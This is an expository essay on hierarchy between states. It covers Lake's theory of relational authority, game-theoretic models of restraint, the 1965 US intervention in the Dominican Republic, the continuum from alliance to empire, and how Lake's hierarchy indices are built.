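Krasner and Lake both reject the idea that every state is fully sovereign, but they disagree about what happens when one state gains authority inside another. Krasner sees Westphalian sovereignty as a norm that governments can break or bargain around without abolishing it. Lake treats sovereignty as something a state can divide and transfer in part.

In Krasner's view, Micronesia's Compact compromises its Westphalian sovereignty, but Micronesian leaders can still invoke the norm against foreign authority when they find it useful. In Lake's view, if Micronesians accept the arrangement as rightful, authority over defense now belongs to the United States, so a leader who invoked the norm to admit a Chinese warship would be claiming a right that Micronesia had already given up.

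## How does one state gain authority over another?

The Compacts set out in writing what the United States may decide for the islands. Most of the hierarchies Lake studies have no such document. For instance, no treaty gave the United States a general right to discipline governments in Central America, but it did so for much of the twentieth century, and many of their neighbours went along with it. Lake adapts the idea of a social contract to explain how authority can arise without a law to confer it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people without a government would live in such danger that they would do better to obey almost any ruler able to protect them. In Lake's version, the ruler is a strong state and the people are the citizens of a weaker one.

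### The terms of the exchange

The dominant state's role is to supply order. Lake uses the theorist Hedley Bull's definition of order, in which people have some security against violence, their property is not constantly challenged, and they can expect others to keep promises. Between states, this means deterring invasions, settling border disputes before fighting starts, and enforcing the rules that traders rely on. The subordinate state must value this order more than the freedom it gives up.

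Subordinate states comply with the commands that the regional order requires and accept the dominant state's right to issue them. They would not accept its right to make them change their national anthems, because the region's safety could hardly depend on that.

Some subordinates will take the protection and ignore the rules. Others may pick fights with their neighbours because they expect a great power to rescue them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Dominant states reduce it partly by leaving their promises of defense a little vague, so that no subordinate can be certain of rescue. They also punish defectors by cutting off aid or trade, and sometimes by invading. In Lake's theory, other subordinates will often support the punishment because they benefit from the rules too.

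A state strong enough to do all this is also strong enough to rob the countries it protects. They will trust it with authority only if they have reason to think it will stay within limits, so it has to limit itself visibly. It can consult them before it acts, put its forces under a joint command, or withdraw its troops when it said it would. It could also rule by force alone. In the abstract of an article on China's rise published by the Rising Powers Initiative, Lake treats authority and domination as alternative strategies for a powerful state.

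This sequence describes how the parts of the exchange depend on one another, but events may not happen in that order. American authority over West Germany began with a military occupation, which Germans had not agreed to. Lake claims that authority lasts when it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own conduct. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a hierarchy persists than at showing that it began by consent.

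### Who makes the contract

James Morrow, a political scientist, summarizes Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2011) as describing two states that agree, for their mutual benefit, that one will accept the other's authority. In Lake's own, slightly different formulation, the agreement is between the dominant state and the individual citizens of the subordinate state, who can grant authority to a foreign state just as they grant it to their own government. The difference matters because a president may sign an agreement that the country's citizens do not support.

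Citizens seldom get to vote on granting another state authority, however. Palauans voted on their Compact several times, but Lake usually has to infer consent from what people tolerate. He counts citizens as granting authority over defense when they invite foreign bases or acquiesce in them, and as granting authority over monetary policy when their country adopts the dollar. Acquiescence is weak evidence of consent. In Ecuador, for example, the president announced in January 2000, during a banking collapse, that the country would switch to the dollar. Protesters and army officers drove him from office less than two weeks later, but his successor kept the dollar. In his later work, Lake pays more attention to the local groups through which the United States rules, and in *How to Run an Empire*, Lake (2020) calls hierarchy illegitimate where that group is small.

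Authority must come from a group because one person's consent gives a ruler no right over anybody else and very little practical help. If every motorist in a city refused to pay parking fines, the police could not collect them, but they can easily collect from a few who refuse when everyone else thinks the fines are fair. Lake quotes the political theorist Richard Flathman, who thought that sustained coercion was impossible without substantial agreement within a group. Once enough people accept a ruler, the ruler can enforce commands on those who don't, and the grant of authority binds them as well.

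Subordinates can also protect themselves by acting together. A dominant state loses nothing when one villager decides that it has gone too far. To penalize it for an abuse, many people have to recognize the abuse and withdraw their cooperation at about the same time. This is easier if they have somewhere to meet and a shared idea of what the dominant state promised, and a treaty or a regional council can supply both.

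### A worked example

A simple repeated game shows when restraint is worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative, since real states could not measure these values so precisely. Suppose a subordinate state gains 10 a year from order and loses 3 by ceding authority, for a net gain of 7. It would get 5 on its own, so it accepts the dominant state's authority and is 2 better off.

The dominant state has to pay for patrols and bases, but the subordinate's compliance is worth more to it than they cost, so it nets 2 a year as long as it restrains itself. It could instead exploit its position, perhaps by seizing the subordinate's oil revenue, and take 8 in one year. The subordinate would then withdraw its consent, and the dominant state would get 0 every year after that.

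Whether 8 now is better than 2 a year forever depends on how much the dominant state values the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit received next year. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 when it is a year away and 1.62 when it is two years away. The value of restraint is the sum of all these payoffs:

2 + 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2/(1 − d)

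Restraint is worthwhile if 2/(1 − d) is at least 8. This requires 1 − d to be at most 0.25, so d must be at least 0.75.

The discount factor depends on patience, but it also falls if the dominant state thinks the relationship may soon end for some other reason. A perfectly patient government that saw a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its position would have a d of 0.7, and it would take the 8.

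Changing the other numbers changes the threshold:

| Gain from one abuse | Yearly return after the abuse | Lowest d at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 2 | None |

Restraint requires more patience when the prize is larger. The last two rows matter more for Lake's theory, because they drop the assumption that the dominant state gets nothing once it loses consent. If it can extract 1 a year by force, d has to be at least 0.86. If it can extract 2, as much as it got with consent, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. So the subordinate's consent protects it only if ruling without consent would be appreciably less profitable.

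The example also assumes that the subordinate never forgives, which may be unrealistic. After an abuse, both sides would gain by returning to the old arrangement, since the subordinate would have 7 instead of 5 and the dominant state 2 instead of 0. But if the dominant state expected forgiveness after three years, it would gain by abusing its position at any d below 1. To deter abuse, the subordinate therefore has to withhold forgiveness for longer than is in its own interest.

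The subordinate accepts because the deal is worth 7 to it and independence is worth 5, but a strong state may be able to reduce the value of independence. If the strong state made independence so dangerous that it was worth only 1, the subordinate would accept a deal worth 2. In the equations this looks the same as a willing exchange, though Krasner would call it coercion.

### Making restraint believable

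Subordinate states cannot directly observe how much another government values the future (its discount factor). They judge this by the government's actions, especially whether it accepts limits that would hinder a state planning to exploit them. For example, a state that plans to seize its neighbours' oil has little reason to give them a say in where its troops go.

Such limits are weak, because no council can physically stop a much stronger member from using its army, and that member may well ignore a vote if the stakes are high enough. In the example, an institution does not remove the 8, but it can still make abuse less attractive by helping subordinates agree that an abuse has happened and withdraw their consent together. This works only if somebody responds when an abuse is identified.

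A dominant state that restrains itself must also be able to punish subordinates, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether a punishment is an abuse of power. A state that removes a subordinate's government may be enforcing a rule that the whole region accepts, or it may be serving its own interests. In Lake's theory, the difference depends on what the other subordinates think, which is one reason he studies regions as well as pairs of states.

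### Why hierarchies cluster by region

American authority is concentrated in a few parts of the world. Lake estimates that from 1950 to 2000 it covered nearly every country in the Western Hemisphere and, during the Cold War, much of Western Europe, but that American authority over security was almost absent from South Asia and southern Africa. Of the 13 countries that had merged their currencies with the dollar by 2000, nine were in Latin America. Lake gives three reasons for this pattern.

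The order a dominant state provides can also benefit neighbours that haven't accepted its authority. If the American navy deters an attack on Honduras, El Salvador is safer too, though it has conceded nothing in return. To bring such a neighbour under its authority, the dominant state can threaten to side with its subordinate in any dispute between the two, which gives the neighbour a reason to join so that it is no longer at a disadvantage. Lake accepts that in extreme cases the dominant state can also threaten force. Either threat makes independence less attractive, so a hierarchy may spread through a region much less voluntarily than it began.

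Western Europe in the late 1940s is his main example. The United States protected the countries west of West Germany from the Soviet Union by defending West Germany, and from the Germans by controlling it. American officials worried that the Europeans would rely on this protection and spend little on their own armies. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty therefore committed members to "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". A 1949 law required countries that took American military aid to grant the United States facilities and operating rights, and the alliance's supreme commander in Europe has always been an American officer. The United States had its strongest leverage over Germany's rearmament, which it could threaten to carry out on its own if necessary, and it made its promise to keep troops in Europe conditional on that rearmament.

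Each additional subordinate also costs less to protect. A state needs ships, aircraft and a nearby base to defend one country in the Caribbean, and can then defend a second for much less. The United States used its bases in Panama to train and resupply the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s, and to overthrow Panama's own ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989. Lower costs allow a dominant state to offer the same protection in return for less authority. The savings are regional because a base in Panama does not help to defend Korea.

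Lake suggests that the third reason, mutual legitimation, may be the most important. When several neighbours accept a dominant state's authority, each one's acceptance helps that state enforce its rules on the others. In 1962 the members of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas, declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against. Two years later they voted for mandatory sanctions on Cuba, which lasted until 1975. Several small Caribbean states approved of and joined the United States' invasion of Grenada in 1983.

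Lake argues that such backing can preserve a dominant state's authority over a country whose own people have rejected it. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory, in which the subordinate state's citizens confer authority, because here the neighbours confer it in their place. A state's citizens can bind a dissenting minority because they all belong to one political community that has some way of deciding for everyone. It is much less clear that Hondurans and Brazilians belong to such a community with Cubans, or that Cubans ever agreed to let them decide.

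Realists can also explain the clustering without appealing to authority. A great power can coerce nearby states more easily than distant ones, and bases make it easier to threaten states as well as to protect them. Spillovers and economies of scale are therefore about as consistent with domination as with a contract. Only mutual legitimation is specific to Lake's theory. A case would support it only if the neighbours' approval was more than obedience and affected what the dominant state could do.

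### The Dominican Republic before 1965

Lake's example is the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965. By then the United States had been providing order in exchange for authority over the country, on and off, for sixty years. The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines and Irregular Warfare, 1898-2007* describes a 1907 treaty under which American officials collected Dominican customs duties and paid foreign bondholders first. The Dominican government also had to get Washington's approval before it borrowed any more abroad, and Washington for its part helped it obtain a loan of $20 million.

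American officials knew that this arrangement needed some assurance of restraint. In the U.S. Department of State's *The Department of State to the Dominican Legation* (1915), they wrote that the head of the customs service should serve only Dominican interests and behave like a faithful Dominican official. Under the same note, only the president of the United States could appoint the service's staff. A year later American marines occupied the country and stayed until 1924.

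Rafael Trujillo, who had risen through a police force that the marines created, ruled as dictator from 1930. His government was very quick to support the United States in the Second World War. In ADST's *Dominican Republic*, a collection of interviews with American diplomats, one of them, Belton, recalled that after Pearl Harbor Trujillo asked to know the minute Washington declared war, so that his country could be the next to do so. Belton also said that Trujillo had been perfectly willing to flirt with Germany and Japan until then, and that he "knew where his bread was buttered". His support looks like the deference that Lake expects from a subordinate, but it may have been self-interest.

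Kraus, in *Prelude to the Storm*, describes the intervention of 1965 as the culmination of a strained and often hostile relationship that had deteriorated through the 1950s and early 1960s. After assassins killed Trujillo in 1961, Dominicans elected Juan Bosch, a left-leaning writer, as president. The army overthrew him in September 1963, seven months after he took office. American intelligence analysts, in a report printed in *Foreign Relations, 1964–1968, Volume XXXII*, thought many of the plotters acted out of self-interest and used communism as an excuse. According to HistoryCentral's *US Sends Troops to Dominican Republic*, President Kennedy cut off aid after the coup and President Johnson restored some of it.

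### The intervention

On 24 April 1965 a group of officers rebelled to bring Bosch back. Other officers resisted, and the capital, Santo Domingo, fell into civil war. Four days later American marines began to land. Johnson explained in *Statement by the President Upon Ordering Troops Into the Dominican Republic* that Dominican military authorities had said they could no longer guarantee the safety of Americans there. NZPA-Reuter's 29 April report, *U.S. Marines Sent To Santo Domingo*, described 400 marines arriving by helicopter on a polo ground beside the hotel where Americans were waiting to leave. American officials said the marines had not taken sides.

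Few people believed this for long. The authorities who had asked for help were one side in the war. On 2 May Johnson said on television that communists had taken over the revolt and that the American nations would not permit another communist government in the hemisphere. About 23,000 American troops eventually went ashore, and they set up a corridor through Santo Domingo that cut the rebel forces in two. In Lake's terms, the United States was now disciplining a subordinate. But it was enforcing its own rule, and the rebels had risen to restore a president whom Dominicans had elected.

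Johnson had sent the marines without asking the OAS. Its charter barred any state or group of states from intervening in another's affairs "for any reason whatever", which appeared to rule out the landing. Once the troops were ashore, Washington asked the organization to help. On 6 May, OAS members voted to create an Inter-American Peace Force, which would combine the American troops with Latin American ones. Fourteen voted in favour, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Mexico, Chile, Uruguay, Peru and Ecuador voted against, and Venezuela abstained. The fourteen included the Dominican delegate, whose government had collapsed in the first days of the revolt.

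A Brazilian general took command at the end of May. Lake notes that the Latin American contingent, at its largest, was less than 14 per cent the size of the American one, and was important mainly as a symbol. Brazil sent most of these soldiers, a year after its army had seized power. Honduras, Nicaragua and Paraguay, which sent most of the others, were also under military or dictatorial rule, while democratic Costa Rica sent a few policemen. The Academia Dominicana de la Historia's *Historia General del Pueblo Dominicano Tomo VI* cites a Dominican magazine article from that October titled "The Inter-American Force of the Dictators".

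### Did the OAS make it legitimate?

Lake takes the vote as evidence that other subordinates legitimated what the United States had done. Some of the record supports him. The United States worked hard to get the vote, which would make little sense if it thought force was enough. It accepted a foreign commander, though an American general served as his deputy and led the American troops. Diplomats working for the OAS negotiated a provisional government that took office in September 1965, an election followed in June 1966, and the last foreign troops left that September. The intervention was restrained compared with the eight-year occupation that began in 1916.

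The vote is weaker evidence. Goodhart (2021) warns that scholars often infer legitimacy from support for an order. A military government that had American aid and feared its own leftists had strong reasons to vote yes, whether or not it thought Washington had a right to send troops. Lake writes in the same article that the OAS has largely been an instrument of the United States. If so, its approval is weak evidence of independent consent. But five governments voted no, so members could refuse, which makes the other votes a little more informative.

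The OAS also voted too late to decide whether the intervention should begin. Thousands of American troops were already in Santo Domingo, and a no vote would probably not have removed them. The members could still influence how the intervention continued and ended. The legal scholar Ved Nanda, who examined the American justifications soon afterwards, wanted procedures that would let regional and universal organizations, rather than individual states, regulate the use of force, a role the OAS did not have in 1965.

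Consent is even harder to find among Dominicans, whose agreement Lake's contract requires. Thousands of them had taken up arms for Bosch, and some fought the Americans. By the end of June 1965, 24 American servicemen had died and 156 had been wounded, according to the Defense Department's annual report, reproduced by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Far more Dominicans died. In the 1966 election, Joaquín Balaguer, who had once served as Trujillo's president, beat Bosch with about 57 per cent of the vote. Foreign troops were still in the country, and Bosch, who feared for his life, hardly left his house during the campaign, which makes it harder to read the result as belated acceptance of the intervention's outcome.

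The intervention also had drawbacks that worried Johnson, who had ordered it. On White House tapes edited by Coleman (2015), he tells aides less than a month after the landing, "I don't want to be an intervenor". One drawback was the reaction of other American states. The United States hoped to make the peace force permanent so that it would have a standing arrangement for the next crisis, but too few Latin American governments would agree. They had been willing to approve one intervention after the fact but would not accept a general right to carry out more.

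## What forms lie between an alliance and an empire?

Latin American governments refused to make the peace force permanent, and so kept the decision about what to do in the next crisis. No agreement between states can provide for everything, so it matters who may decide what it leaves open. Economists call the right to make those decisions the residual right of control. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, used it to arrange security relations along a continuum from alliances, in which each state keeps its residual rights, to empires, in which the dominant state holds them.

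### From diplomacy to empire

In Lake's later work, the continuum begins with diplomacy, where states negotiate but neither can decide anything for the other. For example, in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link. Each government still decided for itself when to use the link and whether to believe the other's messages.

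An alliance commits its members to help each other, but each member judges whether that commitment covers a particular war. Italy had an alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1882. When both went to war in 1914, the Italian government decided that the treaty covered only defensive wars and stayed out. In 1915 Italy entered the war on the side of Britain, France and Russia.

In a sphere of influence, the dominant state may forbid the subordinate to ally with another great power, but the subordinate makes its other decisions itself. In a 1948 treaty, Finland promised the Soviet Union that it would not join any coalition directed against it. Finland kept its own parliament, army and market economy.

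Korea went through the remaining forms in five years. In 1905 Japan, whose troops already occupied the country, took over its foreign relations. This made Korea a protectorate, in which the dominant state decides most questions of foreign policy and defense. From 1907 Korean laws and senior appointments also needed the approval of Japan's resident-general. Korea was still legally a separate state, so this arrangement was close to informal empire. In 1910 Japan annexed Korea and made it part of an empire in the full sense, in which the dominant state has the right to decide almost anything.

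The Korean emperor never accepted the treaty of 1905, and tens of thousands of Koreans took up arms against the Japanese. The 1996 continuum still covers this case because it classifies relations by who makes the decisions. Lake's later definition of hierarchy also requires subordinates to regard the dominant state's decisions as rightful, so by that definition Japan had a great deal of control over Korea but very little authority.

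### The economic counterpart

Lake later put economic relations on a separate continuum that begins with market exchange, in which each government runs its own trade and monetary policy. For example, Britain and France cut their tariffs on each other's goods by treaty in 1860, but France remained free to change course and adopted a much more protectionist tariff in 1892.

In an economic zone, the dominant state may forbid the subordinate to deal with rival great powers, much as it may forbid alliances in a sphere of influence. In July 1947 Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to a conference in Paris on the Marshall Plan, the American program of aid to Europe. Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow, and within days they withdrew their acceptance. The foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, reportedly said he had gone to Moscow as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as Stalin's lackey,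 which suggests he did not think Stalin had the right to give the order.

In a dependency, the dominant state regulates broad areas of economic policy. The Dominican Republic came close to this under its 1907 customs treaty with the United States.

A state can be subordinate to another in defense but not in economic policy, or the reverse. Under the security treaty of 1951, Japan hosted American forces and could not grant bases to any third country without American consent, yet its government used quotas and tariffs to keep out American cars. Informal empire usually means that the dominant state controls both defense and economic policy, as the Soviet Union did in much of eastern Europe.

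### Why states choose one form over another

Lake developed his explanation in the 1996 article and in the book *Entangling Relations* (1999). He adapted it from the economist Oliver Williamson, who wanted to know why firms buy some parts from suppliers and make others themselves. A car company can buy ordinary bolts from anybody. But if only one factory has the presses for its doors, the factory's owner can demand a higher price just before a new model goes on sale. The car company may prefer to buy the factory, even though it will then have to manage the place itself.

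For states, the theory starts with the gains from joint production, which are the benefits of providing security together instead of separately. For example, one fleet with a base in the right place may be able to protect several countries. If the gains are small, a state will rely on its own forces.

If the gains from cooperation are large, a state has to consider what its partner might do with the decisions left to it. The partner could abandon it in a war, drag it into one, or leave it to pay for everything, which Lake, following Williamson, calls opportunism. The expected cost of opportunism is the damage it would do multiplied by the chance that it will happen. Hierarchy reduces this cost because a subordinate has fewer decisions to misuse. The damage is greatest when a state depends on a specific asset, meaning one that would be worth much less elsewhere or with another partner. A harbour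 that controls a strait is a specific asset, while a supply depot usually isn't.

Hierarchy also has governance costs, which rise as the dominant state takes over more decisions. That state has to pay officials and garrisons, reward local allies and put down revolts. It may also have to accept limits on its own conduct so that subordinates will trust it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two costs interact. Suppose a state would gain 20 from defending itself jointly with a neighbour where it has a naval base. The costs depend on the form of the relationship and on whether the base would be easy to replace:

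| Form | Governance cost | Opportunism, base easy to replace | Total | Opportunism, base hard to replace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 1 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 25 |
| Protectorate | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| Informal empire | 9 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Empire | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

An alliance has the lowest cost if the base is easy to replace, leaving a net gain of 15, while informal empire has the lowest cost if the base is hard to replace, but leaves a net gain of only 5. If the gain from joint defense were 12, the state would do better to give up the hard-to-replace base and defend itself alone. Fiercer local resistance would favour looser forms. If every governance cost were 50 percent higher, a protectorate would be the lowest-cost way to keep the hard-to-replace base, at 18.

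The same two costs are central to Lake's later book *Indirect Rule*, which is about dominant states that govern through an allied group in the subordinate country. Lake finds that states are more likely to govern this way when they have large specific assets at risk and governance costs are low.

### Two orders in Europe

Lake illustrated the theory with a puzzle about Europe after 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union each had an army in one half of the continent and wanted to keep the other as far from home as possible, but the United States mostly built an alliance, while the Soviet Union built an informal empire. Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, each member responds to an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary", so each keeps the residual right to decide what that action is. West Germany was the main exception, because the occupying powers kept control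 of its foreign policy for several years. In the east, the Soviet Union had a decisive say over who governed each country, how they ran its economy and what they did with its army.

In the theory's terms, the United States had less to fear from any single partner because it could defend western Europe from several countries. When France expelled NATO's headquarters, the alliance moved it to Belgium within about a year, which was expensive but not crippling. Tighter control of western Europe would also have been politically difficult, because voters there would have resented it and American voters wanted their soldiers home.

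The Soviet Union had no substitute for Poland, which lay on the main invasion route from Germany. Hungary and Romania had joined Germany's attack in 1941, and a freely elected Polish government would probably have been hostile. The Red Army was already in all three countries, and Stalin did not have to answer to voters, so control looked easy to maintain. It later took more force and money, as Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and Moscow sold its allies oil well below the world price in the 1970s.

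This explanation is plausible but very hard to test, because nobody can observe the opportunism that hierarchy prevented. A historian can look for evidence of what leaders feared at the time, but leaders who want to control a neighbour have reason to exaggerate the danger. Inferring the danger from the control they imposed would be circular.

Finland shows the problem. It had fought alongside Germany from 1941 to 1944, and its border was close to Leningrad, so the Soviet Union had as much reason to fear it as to fear Hungary. Yet Moscow settled for a sphere of influence, and in 1956 it returned a naval base near Helsinki that it held on a fifty-year lease. A defender of the theory can say that governance costs in Finland would have been too high, since more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers had died or gone missing in the war against it in 1939–40. That may well be right, but if nobody has measured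 either cost in advance, the theory can explain a tight order by high opportunism and a loose one by high governance costs.

Stalin gave a simpler explanation in 1945, when he told the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas that each side would impose its own social system as far as its army could reach. This fits Poland and Hungary, and even Finland, which the Red Army never occupied. It fits Austria badly, because Soviet troops occupied the east of Austria for ten years and then left in return for the country's neutrality, without having installed a communist government. Neither his explanation nor Lake's covers every case. A fair test of Lake's would have to estimate how replaceable each country was before looking at how Moscow treated it.

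### East Germany and the making of interests

Lake takes each government's aims as given and asks which arrangement serves them best. In *Hierarchy under anarchy*, Wendt and Friedheim (1995) argued that this approach misses part of how informal empires work. In these empires, states recognize one another as equals, but the strong still dominate the weak. Wendt and Friedheim challenged two assumptions in mainstream theory. Materialists, who explain politics by things like armies and wealth, assume that authority cannot exist between sovereign states. Rationalists assume that each state determines its own interests, so they overlook how a dominant state might shape what a subordinate wants.

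Wendt and Friedheim used East Germany as their case. A 1955 treaty with the Soviet Union declared it free to run its own domestic and foreign affairs, although Soviet tanks had saved its government two years before and several hundred thousand Soviet troops remained in the country. Its leaders had an unusually strong reason to identify with Moscow, because East Germany was half of a divided nation and might disappear without Soviet support, whereas Polish communists who broke with the Soviet Union would still have had a country to govern. In 1974 East Germany's rulers wrote into the constitution that the country was allied with the Soviet Union forever.

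If a dominant state can shape interests in this way, Moscow both guarded against opportunism and helped create a government that had little wish to defect. This makes Lake's theory harder to apply, because existing hierarchy then partly determines the expected cost of opportunism, so that cost cannot fully explain why the dominant state chose hierarchy.

A rationalist can reply that East Germany's leaders obeyed because they would have lost power without Soviet troops, whatever they believed. But they did not always do what Moscow wanted. When Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms in the 1980s, they refused to copy them. The party's chief ideologist, Kurt Hager, asked in 1987 whether anyone would feel obliged to repaper his flat because his neighbour had done so, and the next year the government stopped distributing a Soviet magazine. They may have refused because they believed in the older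 Soviet model, or because reform threatened their jobs, so the episode does not settle the argument. It shows, though, that East Germany's formal sovereignty had some practical value, since its leaders could invoke it against Moscow when they disagreed.

### Empire as a set of separate bargains

In a 2007 article on the debate about American empire, Daniel Nexon and Thomas Wright looked at the shape of an empire as a whole as well as at each pair of states. Their ideal type of empire is a "rimless" wheel, in which the core has a tie to each periphery but the peripheries have few ties to one another. The core makes a different bargain with each periphery and relies on local intermediaries to govern it. Farrell (2007), in *Cooley on Nexon/Wright on Empires*, praised the article as a really important piece of theory. In a comment under Farrell's post, John Quiggin, an Australian economist, said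 that the article's contrast between empire and hegemony was the opposite of what he would understand by those words.

British India fits the description closely. Britain governed some provinces directly and ruled more than 500 princely states through their own rulers, on terms that varied from state to state. Under a treaty of 1800, for example, the ruler of Hyderabad could not negotiate with other powers without first consulting the East India Company, which then governed British India. The princes had no permanent assembly for discussing common grievances until 1921.

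This structure makes it easier to divide and rule. A prince who rebelled could not count on the others, and the British could use soldiers from one part of India against another. But the core depends on its intermediaries. A ruler who does everything it asks may lose the support of his own people, while one with a strong following at home may stop obeying the core. Different bargains also cause trouble if the peripheries compare them, since each will want the best terms any of the others got.

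The structure of American alliances differed between regions. In Asia, the United States signed separate defense treaties with the Philippines, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan between 1951 and 1954. In Europe, it joined a single alliance whose members met regularly and could take a common position towards the United States. The Asian arrangement is closer in structure to an empire, although South Korea had far more control over its own affairs than Hyderabad did. We therefore can't tell from a state's place on Lake's continuum how easily it could join with others to resist.

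The dominant state is also at a disadvantage when peripheries rarely deal with one another, because they are less able to give it the mutual legitimation that Lake saw in the OAS vote of 1965.

### Leasing a piece of sovereignty

A state that wants a harbour or an airfield may not need to control the country around it. Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt, in *Contracting States* (2009), treat sovereignty as a bundle of rights that governments can separate, so one state can use a base while the other keeps formal sovereignty over the land. Such contracts are often incomplete, because the two governments cannot foresee what they will want in twenty years and may not agree about it. They leave some questions to be renegotiated later.

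Cooley and Spruyt argue that this tends to help the host over time, because the foreign state spends money on runways and docks that it cannot take home, while the host keeps the residual rights and can ask for more at each renewal. The American bases in the Philippines followed this pattern. The 1947 agreement was to run for 99 years, but in 1966 the two governments shortened it to end in 1991. The United States promised annual aid of about $100 million in 1979, $180 million in 1983 and $481 million in 1988. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty by 12 votes to 11, and the last American forces left the following year.

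Under Lake's theory, we would expect more hierarchy where a state has sunk so much into a base, but here the dominant state's control shrank for decades. He could answer that Filipino nationalism had raised the governance costs, and that the end of the Cold War had reduced the gains from joint defense just before the vote. The bases also lost value in June 1991, when a volcanic eruption wrecked one of the two largest.

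The host's leverage also depends on the foreign state being unwilling to use force. In 1997 Russia leased naval facilities at Sevastopol, in Crimea, from Ukraine for twenty years. In 2010 Ukraine extended the lease to 2042 in return for cheaper gas, much as Cooley and Spruyt would expect. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and cancelled the agreements.

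## How is hierarchy between states measured?

Historians can place Finland or Korea on Lake's continuum by reading the treaties and finding out who made the decisions. Doing this for every country in every year would take a long time, and two historians might well disagree. Lake instead used data on troops, alliances, currencies and trade to build two numerical indices, one for security hierarchy and one for economic hierarchy. They cover American authority over other countries from 1950 to 2000.

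### Lake's four indicators

The first measure in Lake's security index is the number of US military personnel in a country divided by the country's population. Lake includes it because he thinks troops give the United States some control over the host's foreign policy. Troops can draw the host into a war, as when the United States attacked Iraqi forces from Saudi territory in 1991 and made Saudi Arabia a target for Iraq. They can also restrain the host. In South Korea, American soldiers near the border made it harder for the South to provoke the North.

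The other half of the security index measures whether a country has allies of its own. Lake counts its alliance partners that are not also American allies and takes the inverse:

alliance score = 1 / (number of partners that the United States does not share)

The count of partners includes the country itself, so it is always at least 1. A country whose allies are all American allies therefore scores 1, a country with one independent ally scores 1/2, and a country with two scores 1/3. A country that has no alliance with the United States scores 0. Lake reasons that an ally outside the American network gives a government another possible source of support.

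The first component of the economic index is the exchange rate, which is scored on four levels. At the lowest level, the currency floats. The second level is a crawling peg, in which the government gradually adjusts the currency's value against the dollar, and the third is a fixed rate. At the highest level, the country either adopts the dollar or sets up a currency board, which issues local money only against reserves of dollars. The tie to the dollar is harder to break at each higher level, and a country at the highest level effectively follows American monetary policy.

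The last indicator is relative dependence on American trade:

trade score = (trade with the United States / GDP) − (trade with China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom / GDP)

These four are the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the result is negative, Lake sets it to zero.

The four indicators are in different units, so Lake divides each by the highest value any country had in 1995. He then adds the two security scores together, adds the two economic scores together, and divides each total by the highest total in 1995.

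Here is the calculation for an invented country, Coralia, with invented figures for the 1995 maxima and the exchange-rate steps numbered 0 to 3:

| Indicator | Coralia | Highest in 1995 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 2,000 among 4 million people, or 0.5 per thousand | 2.5 per thousand | 0.20 |
| Alliances | One independent ally, so 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Exchange rate | Fixed to the dollar, so 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
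| Trade | 30% of GDP with the United States, 10% with the other four, so 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Coralia's security scores add up to 0.70. If the highest total in 1995 was 2, its security index is 0.35. Its economic scores add up to 1.17, and if the highest total was 1.5, its economic index is 0.78.

The alliance indicator has a large effect on the security index. If Coralia's independent alliance lapsed, its alliance score would double to 1 and the index would rise from 0.35 to 0.60, even though the United States would have gained no new right over Coralia. The United States would have to increase its troops there from 2,000 to 7,000 to raise the index by the same amount.

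Scores for other years can exceed 1 because 1995 is the benchmark year. If Coralia had hosted five American soldiers per thousand people in 1955, it would have scored 2 on troops.

### What the indices show

In 1995, Panama was the country most subordinate to the United States in security, and Canada was the most subordinate economically. Canada's economic rank is surprising because its currency officially floated, while Panama used American dollars. Canada had the highest trade score of any country, which must account for most of its lead. Lake gives trade and money equal weight, and someone who thought control over currency mattered more could reasonably rank Panama above Canada.

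In North America, which Lake defines to include Central America and the Caribbean, economic hierarchy fell sharply between the mid-1970s and 1990 and then recovered. In East Asia, security hierarchy was highest during the Korean and Vietnam wars. By 1973, it had dropped far below the levels in the Americas and Western Europe. Economic hierarchy in East Asia rose until the early 1970s and then levelled off. In the Middle East, security hierarchy was above zero only in the 1950s and after 1990.

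Western Europe changed the most. After the Second World War, its governments fixed their currencies to the dollar under the Bretton Woods system, and their countries relied heavily on trade with the United States. By the early 1970s, according to Lake, American economic hierarchy over the region had vanished. It did not end because subordinates withdrew their consent, since the United States had broken the system of fixed rates, largely for domestic reasons.

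The trade formula also lowers European scores. Belgian sales to France reduce Belgium's score, but sales to Germany have no direct effect because Germany has no permanent seat on the Security Council. As Belgium traded more with France, its score could fall even if its trade with the United States did not change.

Lake's regional averages for security need similar care. He uses a fixed list of countries for each region, and his list for Western Europe includes the former communist countries of eastern Europe, which pulled the average down during the Cold War. Without them, Western Europe's security scores look much more like South America's.

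The evidence is less clear on whether American hierarchy as a whole declined. Lake finds that the overall level of security hierarchy fell between the early 1950s and early 1970s and then stayed about the same, while economic hierarchy increased in most regions from the mid-1980s. *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes that reanalyzes Lake's 2007 data, finds that the average country's score on both indices was much lower in 2000 than in 1950. Decolonization may explain part of the difference, since many of the new states had no alliance with the United States. Adding them would lower the world average even if no existing hierarchy had weakened.

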